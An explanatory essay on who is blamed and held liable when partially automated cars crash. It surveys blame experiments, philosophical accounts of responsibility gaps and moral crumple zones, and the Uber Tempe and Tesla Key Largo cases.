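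The participants' judgments could be partly defended. A drunk driver's slow reactions make a crash harder to avoid, but nobody thinks they make him less responsible for it. Similarly, if Robyn was not supposed to be reading the news, the inability to respond was partly Robyn's own doing. Many participants reasoned like this in their written explanations, saying that Robyn had chosen to use such a car, had a duty to supervise it and should have known what the manual required. This defence is weaker when Robyn's mind was wandering, because people can't simply decide to prevent that, and it fails when Robyn was paying attention.

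Few participants mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react, and those who did blamed the driver less. Beckers and colleagues had not told participants about research showing that people supervise automation poorly. Most participants also had little experience of supervising automation, as 201 of the 250 recruits never or rarely drove a partially automated car.

Blame is split far more unevenly between driver and car here than in the stories about Hank, probably because the stories describe the cars differently. Hank's robocar detects the man but stays on course, which readers see as a plain mistake. Robyn's car detects that it cannot cope and requests help, so it seems to have done its job. Yet an engineer might describe either crash in either way, since a request that leaves the driver no time to respond is also a failure. The size of the gap depends heavily on which description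 people are given.

### When people blame the machine more

Other experiments have found the reverse. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), people read about a mistake that led to a crash, made either by a human driving an ordinary car or by a self-driving car. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, they blamed the self-driving car more overall for the same mistakes.

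Franklin and colleagues expected blame to depend on what is difficult for each kind of driver. For example, a drunk person jumping into the road is a hard test of human reactions, while it may be hard for a computer to handle a situation where the only way past a parked vehicle is to cross a line illegally. People did take difficulty into account. In the second study, the average blame per story was 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. But they blamed the machine more than the human in novel and complex situations. The result for simple situations was inconclusive.

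High expectations don't explain this, because participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. Participants may hold machines to a higher standard, accepting a machine's errors only if it drives better than a person. Franklin and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. They found that people who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed them more, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

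Franklin's cars had one driver and the cars in the stories about Hank had two, but this difference only partly explains why the results conflict. The experiment in the table above covered both arrangements. A machine driving alone scored 75.6 and a human driving alone scored 75.7, but when they shared control, the machine's rating fell well below the human's. Sharing control therefore explains why participants judged the machine less harshly than the human in the stories about Hank. It does not explain why Franklin's participants were harsher on machines than on people, because the participants in the Hank experiment treated lone machines and lone humans alike.

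That leftover disagreement may be small. Given the margins of error in the table, the true difference could be about four points in either direction, and Franklin and colleagues say their differences may look small on a 100-point scale. The questions also differed. Franklin's participants rated only the driver, while those who read about Hank rated both a human and the car or its maker. Someone who can also blame a passenger may blame the car less.

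Other studies have found that people blame the human less as automation increases. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises several of them. In 2016, Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues found that people hold humans less responsible at higher levels of automation, partly because they think the human has less control. A year later, the same team found that people still assign some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expect the occupants to have foreseen possible harm. Hank's 32.6 when he was only a passenger is consistent with that finding.

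### Commanders, owners and ambulance crews

If a right to override is enough to attract blame, people in charge of other machines should attract it too. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a story about a war crime. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either an experienced human called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2. The researchers analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany.

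People in the United States, Germany and Japan thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the midpoint in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. As a result of these two differences, the total responsibility they assigned to the pilot and the general was about the same in both cases.

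People therefore assigned the general some of the responsibility that they did not assign to the machine. They did not do this with Hank, whom they blamed about equally for failing to correct a machine and for failing to correct a person. The difference may be because the general chose which pilot to send. Another possible reason is that a human pilot who commits a war crime has decided to disobey the purpose of his mission, which makes his commander look less responsible, while people may see an AI's act as something its commander set in motion. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and a deliberate war crime is a poor model for a failure to notice a pedestrian.

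People may blame a machine's owner even when the owner had no duty to supervise it. In *The Double Standard of Ownership* (Washington and Friedman, 2025), 179 Americans read about a robot, or another subordinate such as a dog, that attacked a man who had entered its owner's garden. The robot did the same thing whether the man was an elderly neighbour with dementia or a criminal. Participants blamed the owner about one point more than the robot on a seven-point scale when the man was the neighbour, and praised the owner 0.7 points less than the robot when he was the criminal.

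Washington and Friedman did not test cars, but if people judge car owners in the same way, the owner of a self-driving car would share the blame for a crash and get little credit for safe trips. People judged employers differently from owners, giving employees more of both the blame and the praise, so they apparently see a robot as more like a pet than an employee.

The ambulance survey by Yamazoe and Yamaguchi shows that professionals may expect to take the blame themselves. They asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine an ambulance that drives itself and never requires the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. They then asked who would be most responsible for a crash:

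| Most responsible party | Ordinary journey | Emergency journey |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

The staff trusted the ambulance less in an emergency, but 30 of the 34 named the same party as responsible for both kinds of journey. Those who named the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average.

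This answer concerns a vehicle that leaves the crew nothing to do at the wheel, so it does not fit the idea that people stop blaming the human once a machine has sole control. The respondents may have been thinking of their professional duty to the patient, which continues even when they are not driving. However, the questionnaire did not describe a particular crash, say whether the crew could have intervened, or define the "operational responsibility" it asked about, so some of the staff may have pictured a crew that was still supposed to supervise. One respondent refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while it was on.

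### Seeing a mind in the machine

Kneer and Christen were surprised that people blame an AI system at all, since it can't suffer a punishment. They suggest that people may think it has intentions. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether seeing an AI system as having a mind makes people blame it more. The systems in the study misbehaved in ways inspired by real incidents, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas.

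In the first study, 180 people divided the responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 7.8% to the AI, 16.9% to the government, 34.8% to the company and 40.5% to the programmer. People who thought the AI could plan or feel gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

The other two studies tested the effect of giving the AI a human-like character. In one, with 163 participants, some read about a vaccine allocation system described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and owns a dog. They blamed the AI more than the other participants did (3.0 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale), but did not blame the company or the programmer less. In the other, 101 people read about a video filter that had shown violent cartoons to a small child. Describing the filter as a guitar-playing character called Tony raised its share of the responsibility from 5.8% to 10.2%,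 and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

That fall is Joo's evidence that companies could use a likeable AI as a scapegoat, but it is weak evidence. Participants in the video study again had to make the shares total 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller one for someone else. In the vaccine study, where participants could blame each party as much as they liked, the company's rating rose slightly, though not significantly. Joo also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and both results for the video filter would miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-tailed test.

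None of this involved driving, but carmakers are starting to give cars a voice and a personality. Joo's results suggest that drivers might blame such a car a little more for its mistakes, but give little reason to think that its maker would escape blame.

### What a written story can predict about a jury

Based on their results, Awad and colleagues expected jurors to favour carmakers when both the car and its driver had failed. They thought this would leave carmakers under too little pressure to build safer cars, and suggested regulation to correct it. They compared the situation with the years before the 1960s, when manufacturers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries because people blamed crashes on bad driving. In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the journal version, co-author Iyad Rahwan says more cautiously that the public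 "and perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve the technology and its makers.

"Absolve" is too strong a word for these ratings. When the machine drove and Hank monitored it, he scored 70.2 and the car or its maker scored 59.5. If a jury divided responsibility in the same proportion, Hank would bear 54% and the maker 46%. With the 2.6-point gap from the study of 2,000 people, the split would be almost even. Either split would leave the maker with a large share of the damages. A jury can hold both parties responsible, as one in Florida did in 2025 over a fatal Tesla crash in Key Largo.

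This conversion is only an illustration, because rating each party separately is a different task from dividing fault between them, as jurors do. Joo's results changed when the shares had to add up to 100%. A jury may also have to decide first whether the manufacturer did anything wrong under the law. If it decides the manufacturer did not, the manufacturer's share is zero, even if the jurors dislike the car.

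Franklin and colleagues point out that small differences in individual opinion can grow into larger differences in public opinion, and the same can happen in a jury. Suppose 60% of people would blame the driver more than the maker, and a court picks 12 jurors at random. Jurors who blame the driver more would form a majority on about 67% of juries, and those who blame the maker more on only 16%, with the rest evenly split. Deliberation could strengthen this lead, or one juror with a good argument could overturn it.

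Jurors also spend days hearing details that the stories leave out, such as how many seconds the driver had, what the manufacturer knew about the fault and what it promised in its advertisements. Expert witnesses can explain how badly people supervise automation, which Beckers's participants were never told. Mock jurors who learned how often a medical AI made mistakes tended to be more favourable to the radiologist. Facts of this kind may also change verdicts on drivers, but none of these experiments tested that.

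The direction of an effect within one experiment is a better guide than the size of any rating, because participants were randomly assigned to read nearly identical versions. On that basis, a lawyer for a carmaker should stress that the driver could have overridden the car, and a lawyer for the driver should look for a mistake that only the machine made. A car that wrongly swerves or brakes while a human is driving well would be especially hard to defend. In the first study, participants rated such a machine 83.9 and its driver 19.3.

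These ratings could also influence how people drive. A human who wrongly overrode the machine scored 86.9, while one who wrongly left it alone scored 72.7. A driver who is unsure whether her car has detected the pedestrian, and who worries about being blamed, has a reason to keep her hands off the wheel, even though a Level 2 car relies on her to intervene. Nobody has shown that drivers reason this way in the second or two available, but a professional such as the ambulance driver has time to think about it before setting out.

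## Who is morally responsible for the harm?

The participants in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues held Robyn most responsible even when Robyn had been paying full attention. To judge whether a driver like Robyn deserves that, philosophers commonly look at two conditions:

- Control: the person could have acted differently, and doing so would have made a difference.
- Knowledge: the person knew the relevant facts, or should have known them.

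A driver whose brakes fail without warning can see a pedestrian ahead but cannot stop, so she lacks control. A driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked van could have driven differently, but could not have known the child was there. Neither driver deserves blame. If the first driver's brake warning light had been on for a month, though, she could have prevented the failure by going to a garage, so she would no longer have an excuse.

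### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody meets these conditions. With an ordinary machine, he says, the operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator can control the machine, and by using it she accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has a manual of this kind, though an unwritten one. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

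His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on. If it stores them in a neural network, nobody can read them.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict what the machine will do in a particular situation.
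4. A human supervisor often can't make up for this, because the machine works too fast, has better information, or serves places where there is no expert.
5. It would therefore be unjust to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible for some of the harm these machines do.
6. Society will not give the machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of his examples, a robot dog teaches itself to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the galloping, and the parents who switched the robot on may have had no reason to expect it.

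The argument applies less well to a car whose software changes only through updates, because the manufacturer can test the version it sells. However, no test covers every junction.

The inference from steps 1 and 3 to step 5 is more doubtful. Matthias assumes that a responsible person must be able to predict the particular event. He dismisses statistics in a footnote, arguing that knowing how 97% of lifts perform does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But someone who throws bottles off a roof into a busy street can't predict whom they will hit either, yet is plainly responsible for the injuries. In another footnote, he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of their dangers.

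### Knowing the odds

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a manager can be culpable for putting a car on public roads while knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. They compare the manager to a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon that then kills civilians. They are less sure that the developers are culpable, since developers have less say in whether to sell the car.

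Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous swerve once in 5 million kilometres, and the cars that use it travel 5 billion kilometres a year. The manufacturer should expect about 1,000 swerves a year. If drivers correct 99% of them, about ten will end in a collision. Nobody can predict where, but if the collisions are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000.

Someone can foresee harm without being to blame for it. If the same journeys would have produced thirty collisions without the system, selling it may have been the right decision. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would also accept blameless accidents with AI, provided the technology reduces risk overall, minimises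 the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as technically possible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not on what it means for AI. They also worry that the word "feasible" would leave engineers to judge their own work. Courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of acceptable practice.

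Pedestrians have not agreed to this risk. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) consider a related objection from the philosopher Patrick Lin, who imagined automated cars that save 20,000 people a year but are implicated in 4,000 new deaths. They answer that the cars should be judged by the risk each person faced beforehand. For example, a glued-in windscreen may occasionally delay a rescue, but fitting one was still in the victim's interest. This answer fails if the cars make the roads more dangerous for an identifiable group, for instance because the software is bad at recognising wheelchairs.

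Some people in the industry also trace a car's decisions back to humans. *‘That’s just weird’* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports interviews with 46 experts, 33 of whom had direct experience developing automated vehicles. Sixteen said that a car's life-and-death decisions come from outside the car, mainly from its designers. One insisted that a human must have been in charge at some point, though "not necessarily in the last milliseconds". But six experts worried that nobody could see how the software reaches its decisions, and one of them doubted that anyone could trace a decision back to the programmer or ethics committee behind it.

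Sixteen of the 46 interviewees mentioned the idea in conversation. The other 30 did not mention it, so the count does not show how many of them would agree. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, mostly with people working in Europe and the United States. They concerned choices about whom to kill, not ordinary failures such as a misread lane marking. Saying that a decision comes from the designers also does not settle whether they deserve blame for it.

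### A duty to intervene

A manufacturer may reply that the driver agreed to supervise. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that drivers have a duty to supervise as long as supervision prevents accidents. If automation cut accidents by 15% and supervision cut deaths by another 15%, drivers would have a moral obligation to supervise. But the duty covers only dangers that a driver could reasonably anticipate and react to in time.

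Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin expect that most people will be unable to fulfil the duty to supervise once cars drive themselves at least as safely as an average human. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would have one about every 97 years, and few people could stay alert for it. Drivers might also cause accidents by overriding a car that was acting correctly. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say that only data can settle whether supervision still helps at that stage.

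They consider it a form of defamation to blame a driver who never had a real chance to prevent a death. A state that condemns her for causing the death through inattention says something false about her. Writing the duty into a manual does not change this, because it does not make her react faster.

Someone still has to pay for the harm. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that all users of automated cars should share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on distance driven. Their reason is that all users impose a similar risk on others, and the user whose car crashes has merely been unlucky. Users would be responsible for the cost but not blamed for the harm, since they did nothing wrong.

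Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject blaming the individual user for a crash, because two people who behaved identically would then deserve very different amounts of blame depending on whether their car crashed. But people often do blame others according to the outcome. A speeding driver who kills a child gets far more blame than one who drives just as fast down an empty street. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this practice is mistaken. Anyone who thinks it is right has less reason to accept their conclusion about automated cars.

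Sharing the cost among users compensates the victims but could leave manufacturers with little reason to improve their cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would keep manufacturers responsible, but limit that responsibility so that it does not stop them from developing safer vehicles. They would still hold a company responsible if it knowingly sold a car with a major safety defect, as they say happened with the Ford Pinto.

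### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby accept that medical AI whose workings nobody can see creates responsibility gaps. They argue that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they are not strictly blameworthy for. Similarly, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may apologise and pay for it without having been careless.

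A carmaker could do this by explaining a crash to the victim's family, compensating them and correcting the fault. But this approach depends on volunteers, and a company may decline, or apologise and change nothing. A driver who feels terrible about a death may also accept more than her share of the responsibility, which would benefit everyone else involved.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems. The examples here apply them to driving.

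| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a crash |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain what they did and why | An engineer cannot tell a victim's family why the car swerved |
| Public accountability | Officials who can answer to the public | A road agency cannot explain its approval of a car because the software is a trade secret |
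| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | A manager thinks only about the system's technical benefits |

A remedy for one responsibility gap may do nothing for another. Software that can explain its decisions might help the engineer explain a crash to the victim's family, but an explanation produced a week later would not have given anyone control at the time. Making the company pay regardless of fault helps the victims, but a rich company may pay without changing what it does.

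These gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that nobody deserves much blame for the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Automated driving adds more parties, including the software supplier, the drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers.

Compensation may also leave people wanting someone punished. When nobody deserves punishment, there is a retribution gap, a term in the title of a 2016 paper by John Danaher. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci credit Danaher with observing that this may make people want to find a scapegoat.

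### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people are likely to blame a human operator who had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame for the harm, a moral crumple zone leads people to blame the wrong person, and they may overlook others who had more control.

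Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

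Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed a control room that misled them, and the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

In Elish's account, operators do not always get the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the press blamed the computer. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had also had no way of seeing the malfunction. Moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident makes news immediately.

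Rules can also help shift blame onto the human operator. Elish says that under the standards for certifying autopilots, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that malfunctioned. A fixed minimum warning time for cars could shift blame onto drivers in the same way.

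The concept of a moral crumple zone is harder to apply when the operator was also careless. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. But the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking down. She may deserve some blame and still have received too much. Elish defines the term without specifying how much control counts as "limited", so deciding whether someone is a moral crumple zone requires a separate account of how much blame each party deserves.

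### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want designers to prevent both unfair blame and responsibility gaps. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They give it two conditions, which apply to the whole arrangement of machines, people and rules:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
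- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that this person must understand what the system can and cannot do, and must know that others may rightly hold her responsible and be able to live up to that role.

Neither condition requires a person to be driving. A driverless car might meet both if it has its own lane, signs it can read and traffic it can predict, while a supervised car can fail them. For example, the cruise control of the Ford in San Antonio did not respond to stopped cars at motorway speed, although everyone involved had reason to want it to brake. Ford's engineers knew about this limit, but they were not in the car, and the driver had not learned about it from the manual.

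Tracing also fails if the necessary qualities belong to different people. The managers may understand the system but lack the motivation to prevent accidents, while the drivers have the motivation but lack the skill. Both groups then have an excuse, and nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

The tracking condition depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the Tempe car was on the road because Uber wanted to develop its technology and Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. A car could serve both aims perfectly and still endanger pedestrians. To say that the pedestrian's safety should have come first, we need a moral view about whose reasons take priority, and the tracking condition doesn't supply one.

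### One second's warning

Suppose a woman is driving through a town at 50 km/h with a Level 2 system on. She is watching the road with her hands off the wheel, which the system allows. The car has driven this street correctly many times. A man is waiting on a traffic island ahead. The software misreads a worn lane marking, the car turns towards the island and an alarm sounds. One second later the car hits and kills him.

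She brakes after 0.9 seconds, about as fast as people in a laboratory who only had to brake for a red stop sign. By then the car is 1.4 metres from the man. Even if the car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it hits him at about 47 km/h.

The manufacturer knew from its tests that the software swerves like this about once in 5 million kilometres, but did not know where it would happen. It relied on drivers to correct the swerves, and the manual says that the driver must supervise at all times.

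| Position | Who is responsible? | Premise that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | A responsible person must be able to predict this particular swerve |
| Accepted risk | The managers who chose to sell the system, if the risk was unreasonable | Knowing that some cars will swerve is enough |
| Tolerable accident | Nobody, if the manufacturer took every feasible precaution | Reasonable care removes blame, even for foreseeable deaths |
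| Sharing among users | All users share the cost, and the driver deserves no blame | Imposing a risk creates a duty to pay even without wrongdoing |
| Voluntary responsibility | Whoever takes it on, most naturally the manufacturer | People can accept responsibility for things they are not to blame for |
| Moral crumple zone | Not the driver, though the public will probably blame her | Responsibility should follow actual control |
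| Meaningful human control | Those who designed and deployed a system that relied on an impossible rescue | A person must be capable of the role the design gives her |

None of these positions implies that the driver is to blame for reacting too slowly. She did supervise, and nobody can agree to react faster than humans can, so her agreement to supervise is not a good reason to blame her, though it is the most obvious one. She also chose to switch the system on, but if that choice was wrong, so was the same choice by every other owner who knew as little about the swerves as she did.

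Her responsibility could change if one fact were different. If the car had drifted towards the island over five seconds, she would have had time to steer away, and the duty to intervene would have applied. If it had swerved at the same island the week before, she would have had a reason to switch the system off before reaching it again. Like the driver who ignored her brake warning light, she would then be partly responsible, even though she could do nothing in the last second.

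The manufacturer's responsibility depends just as much on what it knew and could have done. If it had tested the software thoroughly and never seen a swerve, it would not have knowingly accepted this risk, and Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible would be much more plausible. If it had never tested the software on worn lane markings, its ignorance would be its own fault. If it could have limited how sharply the system steers, so that drivers had three seconds instead of one, it would not have taken every feasible precaution, and the comparison with a carefully built bridge would no longer help it.

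## Who is liable when a human was supposed to be supervising?

If the family of the man on the traffic island sued, a court would apply legal tests to decide who has to pay, without having to decide which philosopher was right. A manufacturer can be liable under some of those tests even if nobody there deserves blame.

### What the family would have to prove

In the United States, where most of these cases arise, the rules differ between states, but the main claims are similar.

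Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The driver was watching the road and braked within 0.9 seconds, so she was probably not negligent. The manufacturer may have been, because it knew from its tests that the software sometimes swerved and sold the car anyway.

A design defect claim concerns the product, not how careful its maker was. Florida courts use two tests, which Tesla (2025) summarises in a court filing. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. For the family, the alternative might be a limit on how sharply the software can steer.

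A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the manufacturer told people. The manual says that the driver must supervise, but not that the car may turn towards a traffic island, leaving her one second to react. The family would also have to show that a better warning would have changed the outcome, for instance because she would have left the system off in town.

Under comparative fault, jurors divide the fault in percentages among the parties that contributed to the harm. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish, come on top of compensation and require much worse conduct. In Florida, the claimant must prove that conduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

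### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Most of these questions came up after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, but no jury decided them. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a lit road while the pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across it, away from any crossing.

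According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 113 metres away and could have stopped in about 25 metres by braking hard. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, only as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unidentified object at different moments. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

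By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the system not to brake if braking would only soften an impact, and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

The operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

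The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and faulted Uber for not guarding against it. Uber had assessed risks poorly, had not overseen its operators effectively, and had moved from two operators in each car to one. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB also included the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

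The operator's lapse was therefore both careless and predictable. Its predictability doesn't excuse her, since she was being paid to watch the road, but it makes Uber's decision to rely on her harder to defend.

Prosecutors treated Uber and the operator differently. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Unlike the driver near the traffic island, she had a real chance to prevent the death. But the NTSB had criticised several parties, and only she was charged.

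Uber settled with the woman's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury divided the fault between the company and its operator. That division might not have affected who paid, because American employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work. When a private owner is driving, the driver and the manufacturer are separate defendants, and the division of fault can change what each owes by millions of dollars.

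A jury could not have relied on the NTSB's findings either, because a federal statute bars the agency's accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages. A family that sues has to prove the same facts again with its own experts.

### Key Largo, 25 April 2019

George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. During a phone call, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The two-lane county road ended at a T-junction. The car ran the stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h), where the limit was 45 mph, and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

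McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's cruise control, so the car would not slow down by itself. In the last 75 seconds, the car displayed four visual warnings, including one about this, and sounded an alert to hold the wheel. His hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds.

If a driver ignores enough warnings, Autopilot locks him out, but at the time the driver could unlock it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had done this 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on this journey, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

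Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum and sued Tesla in federal court. Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims that Tesla had built this particular car wrongly and had negligently misrepresented what the car could do, as the law firm WSHB explains in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The claims of design defect and failure to warn went to the jury.

### The case for and against Tesla

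The plaintiffs, meaning Angulo and Benavides's family, made four main arguments. Tesla answered them in a 71-page motion after the trial.

| Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|
| Autopilot should not have worked on that road, because the instructions told drivers not to use it where there were stop signs or crossing traffic | More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only one, a hands-free Cadillac, enforced such a limit |
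| A camera should have checked whether the driver was watching, and lockouts should have lasted longer | Only four cars had such a camera, and sensing hands on the wheel was the best industry practice |
| The car should have warned of the Tahoe or braked for it | No car sold in 2019 would have avoided the crash at that speed, and braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms |
| Tesla did not warn drivers adequately, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, exaggerated Autopilot's abilities | McGee had not read the manual or heard Musk's statements, and he ignored the car's alerts |

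Tesla's comparisons with other cars are relevant because, under Florida law, jurors must consider the state of the art when the product was made. But the comparisons aren't decisive, because a whole industry can adopt a design that is not reasonably safe, and the Cadillac shows that it was possible in 2019 to limit where drivers could use a system.

The comparisons help Tesla most on emergency braking. At the start of the trial, Tesla's lawyers challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped, and Tesla says the plaintiffs never tried to name one.

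Tesla's argument about driver monitoring, that McGee's hands on the wheel showed he was in control, is less convincing because he was looking for a phone on the floor at the time. His case shows how poorly a hand sensor measures attention. A camera might have detected that he was looking away, although the BlueCruise crashes show that cameras can also mistake a distracted driver for an attentive one.

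The hardest question was whether a different design would have prevented this crash. McGee admitted that it was his job to watch the road and that he would have stopped if he had been paying attention. Tesla concluded that he would have crashed in any car. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that opinion speculation, and Judge Bloom left it to the jury. A driver who has to steer may be less willing to search the floor for a phone, but plenty of drivers did so before Autopilot existed, and there is no way to test whether McGee would have.

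In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. This was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*. Tesla says nothing in the record shows which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury accepted. If so, engineers can learn little from the verdict about what to change.

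### How 33% became $243 million

The jury first valued the total harm, regardless of who had caused it. Under the judgment, Tesla then owed its share of that sum plus all of the punitive damages.

| | Full amount | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
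| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Some press reports said that the jury had awarded $329 million. That figure includes the driver McGee's $86.43 million share of the compensation, which Tesla does not owe. McGee had already settled. If he paid less than his share, as seems likely for a private individual, Angulo and Benavides's family bear the shortfall.

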